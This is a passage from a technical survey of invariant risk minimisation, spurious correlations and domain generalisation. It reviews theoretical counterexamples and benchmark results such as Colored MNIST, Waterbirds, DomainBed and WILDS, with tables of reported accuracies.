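For example, let the environmental features be the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. In cow photographs, they average 1 and 0.5 in one country, and 0.5 and 1 in another. Camel photographs have the same averages with the signs reversed. Each feature's relation to the label differs between the countries, but their sum averages 1.5 for cows in both, with variance 2. If cows and camels are equally common, the log-odds of a cow are therefore 1.5 times the sum in both countries. A classifier that uses both this sum and the animal's shape satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower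 loss than one that uses shape alone, so IRM selects it over the shape-only classifier. Data from a third country, with cow averages of 1 and −0.2, would expose the problem, because the log-odds there are only 0.8 times the sum.

If the background is informative enough, a classifier that ignores the animal can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the shape classifier. Real photographs may have thousands of environmental features, but few data sets come from thousands of distinguishable environments.

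The result for non-linear mixtures is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and switches to the ERM solution everywhere else. Nearly all the training data lie in the first region, so the predictor's IRMv1 penalty is tiny. With 1,000 environmental features, the predictor could differ from the ideal one on fewer than one training example in a trillion. In a new environment far enough from all the training environments, it matches the ERM solution on almost every input. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%.

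Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting. But they prove only that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent would find it. The theorem still shows that a low IRMv1 objective, even on unlimited data, is not evidence that a network will ignore the background in an unfamiliar place.

### Predictors that pass the penalty without being invariant

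Even with enough environments, IRMv1 can choose a different predictor from the one that solves the IRM problem it approximates. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two inputs, each +1 or −1. The example simplifies a test with coloured digits, but the inputs could equally be an animal's shape and its background. Shape matches the label in 90% of examples in every environment, while background matches it in 80% in one training environment and 75% in the other.

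The table gives the outputs and losses of three predictors, where the loss is half the squared error. The practical version is IRMv1 in the limit of a very large λ. In the test environment, the background matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Predictor | Output when shape and background are both +1 | Output when shape is +1 and background is −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
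| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical version | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but the outputs they list imply 0.30.)

The practical version of IRM relies on the background even more than ERM does. When both inputs are +1, its output of 0.956 is too high, because the label's average is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other. When the inputs disagree, its output of 0.294 is too low, because the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. The penalty measures only whether multiplying every output by a common factor would lower the loss. In both environments the excess and the shortfall cancel, so no common factor would lower the loss and the penalty is zero. IRM's original constraint requires the label's average at each output value to be the same in every environment,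 which this predictor violates.

Adding more environments of the same kind does not help, because the practical version chooses the same predictor however many are added, as long as the background matches the label in more than 72% of examples in each. Raising λ makes the problem worse here, although it reduced the weight on the gauge in the two-river example.

In this example, the error affects only the predictors' confidence, because shape determines whether each of the three outputs cow or camel. The penalty also never rejects a truly invariant predictor, so its only errors are accepting predictors that are not invariant.

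Kamath and colleagues also found a problem with IRM itself. Several invariant predictors may exist, and the one with the lowest loss in training can have a higher loss than another in other environments. In their example, two inputs each give an invariant predictor. One always has a loss of 0.47, while the other's loss is slightly lower in some environments and slightly higher in others. If the second predictor has the lower loss in all the training environments, IRM chooses it, although its worst-case loss is higher.

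They then ask when invariance in training carries over to new environments. Suppose a dial controls the environment, and turning it changes the data continuously. Even infinitely many training environments from one part of the dial may not be enough, because the data could start to change in a different way further round. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the dial's position, so that their values on any short stretch determine them everywhere, then almost any two environments are enough. This applies to IRM's original constraint when there are finitely many possible inputs. The result that IRM needs more environments than environmental features still holds, because it concerns continuous features, which can be combined in infinitely many ways.

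### When IRM and ERM need different amounts of data

These counterexamples assume unlimited data. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many training examples each method needs and finds that the comparison depends on why the environments differ.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the label's average given all the inputs does not. An example would be photographs from countries with different backgrounds, where people label each picture by looking at the animal. ERM and IRM then approach the same predictor. To get within ν of the lowest expected loss, with a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough for ERM to have

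(8L²/ν²) ln(2|H|/δ)

examples, where L is the largest possible loss and |H| is the number of candidate models. For a large set of models, IRM's bound has a 4 in place of the 2. With a million models and δ = 0.05, that is only 4% more examples, so neither method has a clear advantage.

If the inputs include effects of the label, or features that share a hidden cause with it, ERM remains biased no matter how many examples it is trained on. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that a version of IRMv1 comes within √ε of the causal weights with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², so halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples. The proof assumes that the environments vary enough and that the candidate weights include the causal weights and exclude any close to zero. The result extends to polynomial models, but the number of environments has to grow as nᵖ for n inputs and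 degree p. For a quadratic model with 100 inputs, this means roughly 10,000 environments.

With finite data, IRM's constraint also has to be relaxed, because chance differences between samples leave almost no predictor exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three environments in which even the practical version finds the right predictor. When they changed the error rates of the two inputs by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might, only the zero predictor satisfied the constraint. A finite λ can allow for such differences, but there is no established way to choose it without data from the new environment.

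Lopez-Paz, one of the four researchers behind IRM, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) that the evidence that IRM outperformed ERM was limited. The essay gives several reasons: learners see only some of the environments and finitely many examples from each, each label supplies only a few bits of information, and the optimisation is hard.

### Diversity and number of environments

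We may learn less about a spurious feature from data on twenty nearly identical countries than from data on two very different ones. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much such environments differ with a separation parameter, γ. This is the largest typical difference between environments in a spurious feature's average, among examples with the same invariant features.

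They derive an explicit formula for a linear Gaussian model in which the label depends only on the invariant features and each spurious feature is an effect of the label:

spurious feature = μₑ × label + noise

The multiplier μₑ depends on the environment, as if gauges at different sites used different scales. If the multipliers are the same everywhere, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. If they differ, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

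k(d − k) / (m γ²)

where k is the number of invariant directions, d the number of inputs and m the number of environments. Below about half this critical size, every estimator has a large worst-case error. Above about twice this size, some estimator succeeds, with an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples per environment. Doubling γ cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments, with γ unchanged, halves the number needed from each, so the total stays the same.

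The number of environments still matters. The formula assumes that the environments vary every spurious direction, but γ could be large because of a single feature while others never change. Varying every direction takes at least d − k + 1 environments, which agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues' requirement of more environments than environmental features. Diversity matters more than number only once there are enough environments to vary every spurious feature, or when the spurious features vary in some simpler pattern.

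Zhou and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 20 features. They usually made four of the features invariant and used four environments. When they raised γ from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of invariant features among those selected rose from 20%, the same as random guessing, to 100%. Raising the number of examples per environment from 200 to 2,000 increased the share from 70% to 100%.

### When finding the invariant features is computationally hard

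Even with enough data, an algorithm may be unable to find the answer in a reasonable time. With 20 features, four of them invariant, exhaustive search has to compare 4,845 subsets. With 200 features, 40 of them invariant, it has to compare about 10⁴².

Zhou and colleagues prove that for some problems a much faster method may not exist. They construct data sets with a single invariant direction, which exhaustive search can find from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Any algorithm whose running time is also polynomial would fail to find it, even approximately, if the following assumption is true:

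- There is a prediction problem in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few of the many inputs. A computer can generate examples quickly without knowing the combination, and exhaustive search can find it from polynomially many examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can.

Nobody has proved this assumption. It is motivated by the planted clique problem, which is to find a small group of fully connected points hidden in a random network. Many researchers believe this problem is hard when the group is small enough, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from its hardness.

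The construction takes examples from the assumed hard problem and adds one spurious feature, whose relation to the label differs between environments. Finding the invariant direction would also solve the original problem. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the predictive combination, which would be just as hard in a single environment without the spurious feature. If the assumption holds, the theorem rules out a fast method that works in every case, but it does not show that separating stable features from spurious ones makes a problem hard.

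Many practical problems may be easier. For example, if the invariant and spurious features are already separate and uncorrelated within each environment, an engineer can compute each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and discard the features whose correlation varies. In simulations built with many misleading candidates, the best polynomial-time method the researchers tried needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. These simulations did not use the construction from the proof, so they illustrate a gap between particular algorithms rather than the theorem.

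### Recovering the causal variables themselves

IRM looks only for features that predict one label. Causal representation learning has the more ambitious aim of recovering the hidden causal variables behind the raw measurements and the graph that connects them.

Much of the theory in this field assumes unlimited data. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, give guarantees for finite samples in a linear model:

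X = BZ

Here Z contains d hidden variables that affect one another linearly, X contains p measurements, where p may be much larger than d, and B is an unknown mixing matrix. In each environment, an intervention holds several hidden variables constant, and the learner does not know which ones. For every pair of hidden variables, some environment must fix the first and leave the second free, and another must do the reverse. The number of environments can then grow as slowly as log d. Ten such environments, plus observational data, could be enough for 252 hidden variables.

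Fixing a variable removes its contribution to the variation in X. All the environments that leave a particular variable free share only one direction of variation, the one belonging to that variable, which gives its column of B. Once B is known, the learner can compute Z. To find the graph, Lee and colleagues compare two observational datasets between which the noise of each hidden variable changes by a different factor.

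The average error in B shrinks in proportion to

√(r log(pn) / n)

where n is the number of examples and r is the largest number of variables left free in any environment. With high probability the method also recovers the whole graph, provided that the weakest arrow is strong enough relative to √(d² log(pn)/n). These guarantees cover the interventions' targets too, and allow the noise to be non-Gaussian.

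This is far fewer environments than IRM needs in the linear case, because each intervention holds several variables fixed, while differences between countries or cameras usually shift them only modestly. Biologists can come close to such interventions by disabling several genes at once. The assumptions are much less plausible for photographs, because a photograph is not a linear sum of the objects in it and nobody can hold the background constant across the world.

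### Invariant features that are not causes

Like the methods that compare subsets of columns, IRM can exclude a spurious feature only if that feature's relation to the label changes between training environments. In the example with shape and background, suppose that background matches the label in 80% of photographs in both training environments. ERM's predictor then satisfies IRM's constraint exactly and has the lowest possible training loss, so IRM returns it, however many training countries share the same 80% rate. If a new country reverses the association, so that background matches only 10% of the time, the predictor's loss is 0.33, compared with 0.18 for a predictor that uses shape alone.

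Whether a feature counts as invariant depends on which environments have been collected. The text classification experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) avoid this problem by giving each training environment a different strength of spurious correlation. With real-world data, an engineer has to guess which associations might change and find environments where they do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a representation can also fail in the opposite way, by collapsing to features that are invariant but uninformative.

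Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there is no general recipe for choosing environments, and follows the philosopher James Woodward in treating invariance as relative to a particular set of changes. In the essay's example, a model trained to predict text learns to repeat that Berlin is the capital of France because one large source repeats it, but comparing that source with encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers exposes the error. The comparison would fail if all the sources had copied the error, because it would then look as invariant as a fact.

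## Experiments with a planted spurious feature

Most proofs about training concern linear models or two-layer networks. To test whether larger networks behave the same way, researchers plant a spurious feature in the training data and reverse its association with the label in the test data. Because they know which feature is spurious, how often it agrees with the label and what accuracy a predictor could reach without it, they can identify the mechanism behind a failure much more easily. The results are not evidence of how common such failures are, because the researchers chose the strength of the association and how completely to reverse it.

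### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made each image in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0–4 a preliminary label of 0 and the digits 5–9 a preliminary label of 1.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25% to get the final label.
3. Colour the digit red or green to match the final label, but use the wrong colour in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

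Shape therefore causes the label, and colour is an effect of it. The table shows the accuracy available from each feature alone.

| Feature | First training environment | Second training environment | Pooled training data | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

A predictor that uses both features can't exceed 85% accuracy on the pooled data. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right 65% of the time, so the best predictor always decides by colour. It uses shape only to adjust its confidence, which lowers the log loss from 0.423 nats with colour alone to 0.354. The lowest possible loss with shape alone is 0.562. The best predictor on Colored MNIST uses a spurious feature because some of the labels are flipped. Without the flips, shape would determine the label and colour could add nothing.

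Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks with ERM and with invariant risk minimisation (IRM). They also used ERM on greyscale copies of the images. These are averages over ten runs:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM behaved as the calculation predicts. Its training accuracy, slightly above 85%, is higher than any predictor can average on fresh images, so the network must also have memorised some of its training examples. IRM's accuracy was 17 points lower than ERM's in training but 50 points higher in the test. Removing the colour worked even better, but that requires already knowing that colour is spurious.

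The comparison favoured IRM in how the settings were chosen. According to *Fishr* (2021), IRM's settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which arrived at a penalty weight of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 steps. Kamath and colleagues point out that the search selected the network that did best on the test set, whereas ERM's settings were arbitrary. An engineer without test data containing the reversed colours could not have made that selection.

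Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings for both methods, using squared loss. IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But if they had chosen the settings by performance in the training environments, the network would have done worse on the test images than one that always outputs zero. So IRM can find the shape, but the training data alone was not enough to identify the settings that make it do so.

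Later results depend heavily on how the environments differ. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025), IRM's test accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.2% when the training environments had the wrong colour in 20% and 80% of images instead of 10% and 20%. This is weak evidence for IRM because, if the two environments are the same size, colour then agrees with the label in exactly half of the pooled images, so the best predictor for ERM ignores colour too.

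*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a version of the task on which IRM did no better than ERM, although the task could be solved perfectly from greyscale images. Each label seems to have had its own pair of colours. If so, colour identified the label in every training environment, and IRM had no change in that relationship to detect.

### Varying the difficulty of the task

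A planted feature also lets researchers change one property of the data at a time. Sreekumar and Boddeti did this with points in a plane in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), which used an earlier version of their windmill experiment. In both versions, the network predicts a variable A, and the potential spurious feature B is independent of A only in interventional examples.

When a straight line could separate the two values of A, ERM hardly used B until about 99% of the examples were observational. When the boundary for A was complicated, networks used B, but larger networks used it less. When the values of A overlapped, so that no boundary could separate them perfectly, larger networks relied on B more, especially when there were few interventional examples.

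Network size therefore had opposite effects, depending on why the causal feature was hard to use. A larger network can learn a complicated boundary, but it cannot remove noise from the causal feature. These are tiny networks trained on artificial data, so the pattern may not carry over to photographs. It could still explain why studies disagree about whether larger models are more robust.

### Birds and faces

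The causal feature is unreliable in Colored MNIST but reliable in Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The label is whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the background matches the label in 95% of the 4,795 training images.

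| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

They also used CelebA, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. The spurious feature is gender, which was already associated with hair colour in the data, since about a quarter of the women are blond but only about 2% of the men. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. The third data set was MultiNLI, in which a network classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are associated with contradiction because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences.

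With standard settings, networks trained by ERM correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. On new examples from Waterbirds, their average accuracy was 97.3%, but accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. For CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The networks had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that worked for new ones, as in the theorem on memorising exceptions.

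Preventing memorisation made ERM worse. With a penalty on large weights 10,000 times the usual strength, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7% on the training set and 21.3% on the test set. The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images, so misclassifying them adds little to the average loss.

Sagawa and colleagues' alternative, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. During training, it keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss. The method needs a group label for every training image.

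Group DRO made no difference on CelebA with standard settings, because a network that fits every training example already has a low loss in every group. It worked when a strong penalty or early stopping prevented the network from memorising the examples. The next table gives each method's test accuracy after tuning. Equal sampling means drawing training examples from each group equally often.

| Data set | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Equal sampling, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
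|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Using group labels therefore raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. The same architecture reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, so ERM did not fail because the model lacked capacity or the images lacked information.

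The labels also identify which feature to distrust, which is the hardest question. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, tested what happens when researchers know only some of the relevant groups. In the dataset they used, CivilComments, a classifier has to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions an identity, such as a religion. With labels for only one identity, group DRO scored between 62.9% and 66.7% on the worst of all the groups, depending on the identity, compared with 48.0% for ERM. Incomplete labels helped in this case, but they are not guaranteed to. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always some group whose omission either leaves ERM as one of the best solutions to the remaining problem or allows a solution that is worse than ERM for the omitted group.

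### Features that a network has learned but does not use

A network that labels a duck on grass "landbird" may have failed to learn what ducks look like, or may have learned this but given the background more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, devised a way to distinguish these cases. In an image classifier, many layers turn the pixels into features, and a last layer adds up the features with different weights. The researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey.

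| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background agrees with label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background agrees in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background agrees in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

All four networks recognise the birds almost equally well when there is no background, including the one that never saw an exception in training. A low score does not always come from an association in the training data. The network in the bottom row had no background to associate with the label, yet it did about as badly on ordinary images as the one trained on 95% agreement.

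The researchers then used last-layer retraining, which keeps the features but replaces the last layer with one trained on a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group.

| Data set | ERM, worst group | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by about 1 to 5 points. Except on MultiNLI, the results matched or nearly matched those of group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data.

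This means that on these data sets ERM had learned features that describe the bird, and the fault was mostly in how the last layer weighted them. A network's mistakes are therefore poor evidence about what information it contains. The new last layer was also trained by minimising a loss, but on data in which the background no longer helped to predict the label, much as if someone had randomised it. The features themselves do not indicate which of them are causal.

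One objection is that these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have been able to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on pairs of images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a more complicated picture that determined the label. When the digit always agreed with the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer still recovered the causal feature well if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the digit agreed with the label 99% or 95% of the time, the new layer worked well for all three kinds of picture.

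Retraining the last layer also only partly corrected a network that classified objects by texture more than by shape, because the features themselves needed to change. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81%.

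### Later tests of last-layer retraining

A 2023 study reported that last-layer retraining helps even if the new examples have the same imbalance as the training set. That would be surprising if the benefit came from breaking the association. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested a possible explanation, neural collapse, in which a network's features for all training examples of a class shrink towards a single point. The majority group would dominate that point, while the new examples would not have collapsed. But collapse did not seem to occur during normal training on four standard data sets, and retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the new examples had the original imbalance. The benefit apparently comes from the better balance of the new data, which fits Kirichenko and colleagues' diagnosis.

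Gourabathina and colleagues use no group labels for training or tuning, and rely on the network's own errors instead. They hold out a fifth of the training data, give more weight to examples for which the trained network assigns a low probability to the correct label, and find the few directions in feature space along which those examples vary most. They then correct the network's output along those directions only. Worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA. The method cannot add features, so the ones behind this improvement must already have been in the network. It also needs held-out examples that break the spurious correlation, so it would not help if every waterbird were on water.

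Small differences between such studies mean little. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 46.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, 57.6% in Gourabathina and colleagues' and 72.8% in Puli and colleagues'. Training settings and tuning can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

### Several kinds of planted feature in text

Coloured digits test only one way in which a spurious feature can arise, as an effect of the label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tests three, using book reviews (helpful or not), news articles (four topics) and film plots (thriller or romance):

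- **Effect of the label.** The researchers insert a particular token throughout the text. It agrees with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test. They also flip 20% of the labels.
- **Hidden confounder.** A coin flip affects both the label and an inserted feature. The feature misreports the coin 1% of the time in one environment, 10% in the other and always in the test.
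- **Selection.** The researchers insert nothing, but choose which texts to keep, so that some existing feature agrees with the label in 70% and 90% of the training examples and in none of the test examples.

The table gives test accuracy for ERM, followed by IRM.

| Source of the association | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
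| Hidden confounder | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, but its accuracy was 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. Its advantage tended to grow with the difference between the training environments.

IRM did better here than its record would suggest, which the experiment's design helps to explain. The researchers froze a pretrained language model and trained only a linear last layer, so both methods had the same features and differed only in how they weighted them. Last-layer retraining solves the same kind of problem, but it uses balanced groups instead of IRM's environment labels. Training only a linear layer also avoids the non-linear case, where the theory of IRM is weakest. It is an open question whether IRM would help if the whole language model were trained.

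Two further tests used features whose meaning the language model had already learned. In one, the classifier used short biographies to distinguish between two professions. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of examples in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in none of the test examples. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43% with ERM and 79% with IRM. ERM did worst when the professions were similar. For attorneys and paralegals, it scored 8.4%, and IRM scored only 47.1%.

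In the other test, the researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. ERM's accuracy was 75.9% on unaltered reviews, 87.0% when the name matched the review's sentiment and 57.4% when it did not. With a strong penalty, IRM's accuracy varied much less, from 67.1% to 72.6%, but was lower than ERM's on the unaltered reviews. A weaker penalty reduced the reliance on names less and slightly improved overall test accuracy.

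### Editing a suspected feature out

With ordinary data, nobody has planted the feature, so a researcher has to find out whether the network uses it. An association in the training data is not enough. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test this by intervening on the text:

1. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", and writes each one as a short piece of code that can check any text.
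2. The researchers keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the training data, and that seem to sway the classifier when the correct label is a different one.
3. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
4. If the edits significantly lower the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label, the researchers conclude that it uses the pattern.

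They found ten such patterns in MultiNLI. BERT, a language model from 2018, used nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa used six, although both were trained on the same data. Neither used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though the odds of the associated label were ten times as high when that pattern was present.

In film reviews, the method found ten words or patterns per data set that were strongly associated with positive or negative labels. Only five in one data set and eight in the other occurred often enough to test, and BERT used none of them in the relevant sense. Replacing a word of praise with different praise barely changed its prediction, which suggests that it responded to the sentiment rather than the particular word.

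The edits are imperfect interventions. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. An edit can also change other properties of a sentence, and the researchers often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them. The method misses patterns that no short piece of code can express, such as a writer's style.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to form balanced groups and retrained BERT's last layer. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% Kirichenko and colleagues reached with groups labelled by hand. On MultiNLI, the same retraining lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and made it no more robust. Methods that retrained the whole network improved BERT's accuracy by up to 12.6 points on a separate test in which word overlap is misleading.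 "Learned but not used" therefore seems to describe BERT's handling of toxic comments better than its handling of logical relations between sentences, where reweighting the existing features was not enough.

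## Comparisons on data sets with natural shifts

Other methods have rarely beaten ERM on data sets with natural shifts, such as differences between hospitals, regions or photo collections. ERM can fail badly when a researcher plants a spurious feature and then reverses its association with the label. The comparisons on natural shifts are the best evidence that the theory matters less in practice than these planted examples suggest.

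### DomainBed

Domain generalisation means training on several environments, then predicting in a new one. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for it, but had tested them with different networks, data sets and tuning rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM and group DRO, under identical conditions. Lopez-Paz had helped to design IRM a year earlier, which makes a bias against IRM less likely.

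Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image data sets. Two consist of artificially coloured or rotated digits. The others are PACS, the wildlife camera images from Beery and colleagues, and three other collections of object images (VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet). The researchers hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest and tried 20 random settings for each method. They repeated the study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

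An engineer also has to choose among the 20 settings without data from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing. The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments across all seven data sets.

| Images used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
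| Images from the hidden environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point, whichever way the researchers chose the settings.

Results on the coloured digits depend heavily on how settings are chosen. When settings were chosen by accuracy on held-out training images, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. When they were chosen using images from the hidden environment, ERM scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. The first method in effect repeats ERM, since it favours whichever network predicts best on the training distribution, and on these digits that network uses colour. The near-equal scores under that method are therefore partly due to how the settings were chosen.

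ERM can also match the best rival and still do poorly. On the wildlife camera images, ERM classified 47.2% correctly and the best rival 49.3%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wonder whether ERM does as well as possible on such data or just as badly as the alternatives.

Their version of ERM beat the best published results on four data sets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS, which they credit to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation. On all the data sets except the digits, every method trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images, and one image in ten was converted to greyscale. Recolouring can act as a simulated intervention on colour, so this "plain" ERM already included some of the engineer's knowledge about which features do not determine an image's class.

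### WILDS and later results

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects data sets with shifts that occur in real use. In one, the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals. In another, CivilComments, the comments differ in which demographic groups they mention. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites WILDS and DomainBed among several studies suggesting that no domain generalisation method consistently outperforms ERM.

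Some methods do beat ERM on individual data sets. On CivilComments, for example, Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly higher worst-group accuracy than ERM by retraining the last layer. But they knew which groups to balance, whereas domain generalisation methods usually have only environment labels.

The 2020 scores are now of historical interest, since they come from much older and smaller networks than today's, but the pattern has persisted. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) write that methods based on causal invariance still often lose to ERM on realistic benchmarks. They attribute this to training environments that usually do not identify the invariant features, and to the risk that a model restricted to those features may predict poorly in the environment where it is used. *Causally Inspired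 Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) reports an exception, a method that beat its rivals on both real and synthetic data in average and worst-environment accuracy.

Pretraining makes all these comparisons harder to interpret. PACS and VLCS are too small to train a network from scratch, so researchers start from weights pretrained on a large image collection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that these weights can leak information about the test data. For example, the "photograph" environment of PACS is hardly a new environment for a network pretrained on a million photographs.

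### Causal features in tabular data

Image benchmarks compare algorithms, which might fail simply because they never find the causal features. Nastl and Hardt (2024) avoided this problem in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* by choosing the features themselves. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, whose inputs are meaningful columns such as age or occupation, and used published research and advice from a medical practitioner to judge which columns were causal.

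They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the label and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider set of "arguably causal" features added those with plausible effects on the label and those where influence may run both ways. In five tasks they also identified "anti-causal" features, which are effects of the label. This is how they sorted the columns for predicting a diabetes diagnosis, where the environments are racial groups:

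| Group | Number, out of 25 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal (includes the causal features) | 17 | Obesity, current smoking, diet, exercise |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

They then trained a range of models on each set of features, from tree ensembles to neural networks, and chose the models' settings by accuracy in the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, within the margin of error. Models trained on the arguably causal features came next, and those trained on the causal features came last.

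That ranking alone would be weak evidence against the theory, because leaving out informative features lowers accuracy and some of the causal sets were tiny. The set for hospital mortality had 5 of the 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

The fall in accuracy from old environments to new ones is harder to reconcile with the case for causal features, which are supposed to keep accuracy stable. Nastl and Hardt found that accuracy fell significantly less with all the features than with only the causal ones in seven tasks. Hospital mortality was the only task where it fell less with the causal features, and this was because the model using them always predicted the more common label. Adding the label's effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks where the researchers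 had identified such effects.

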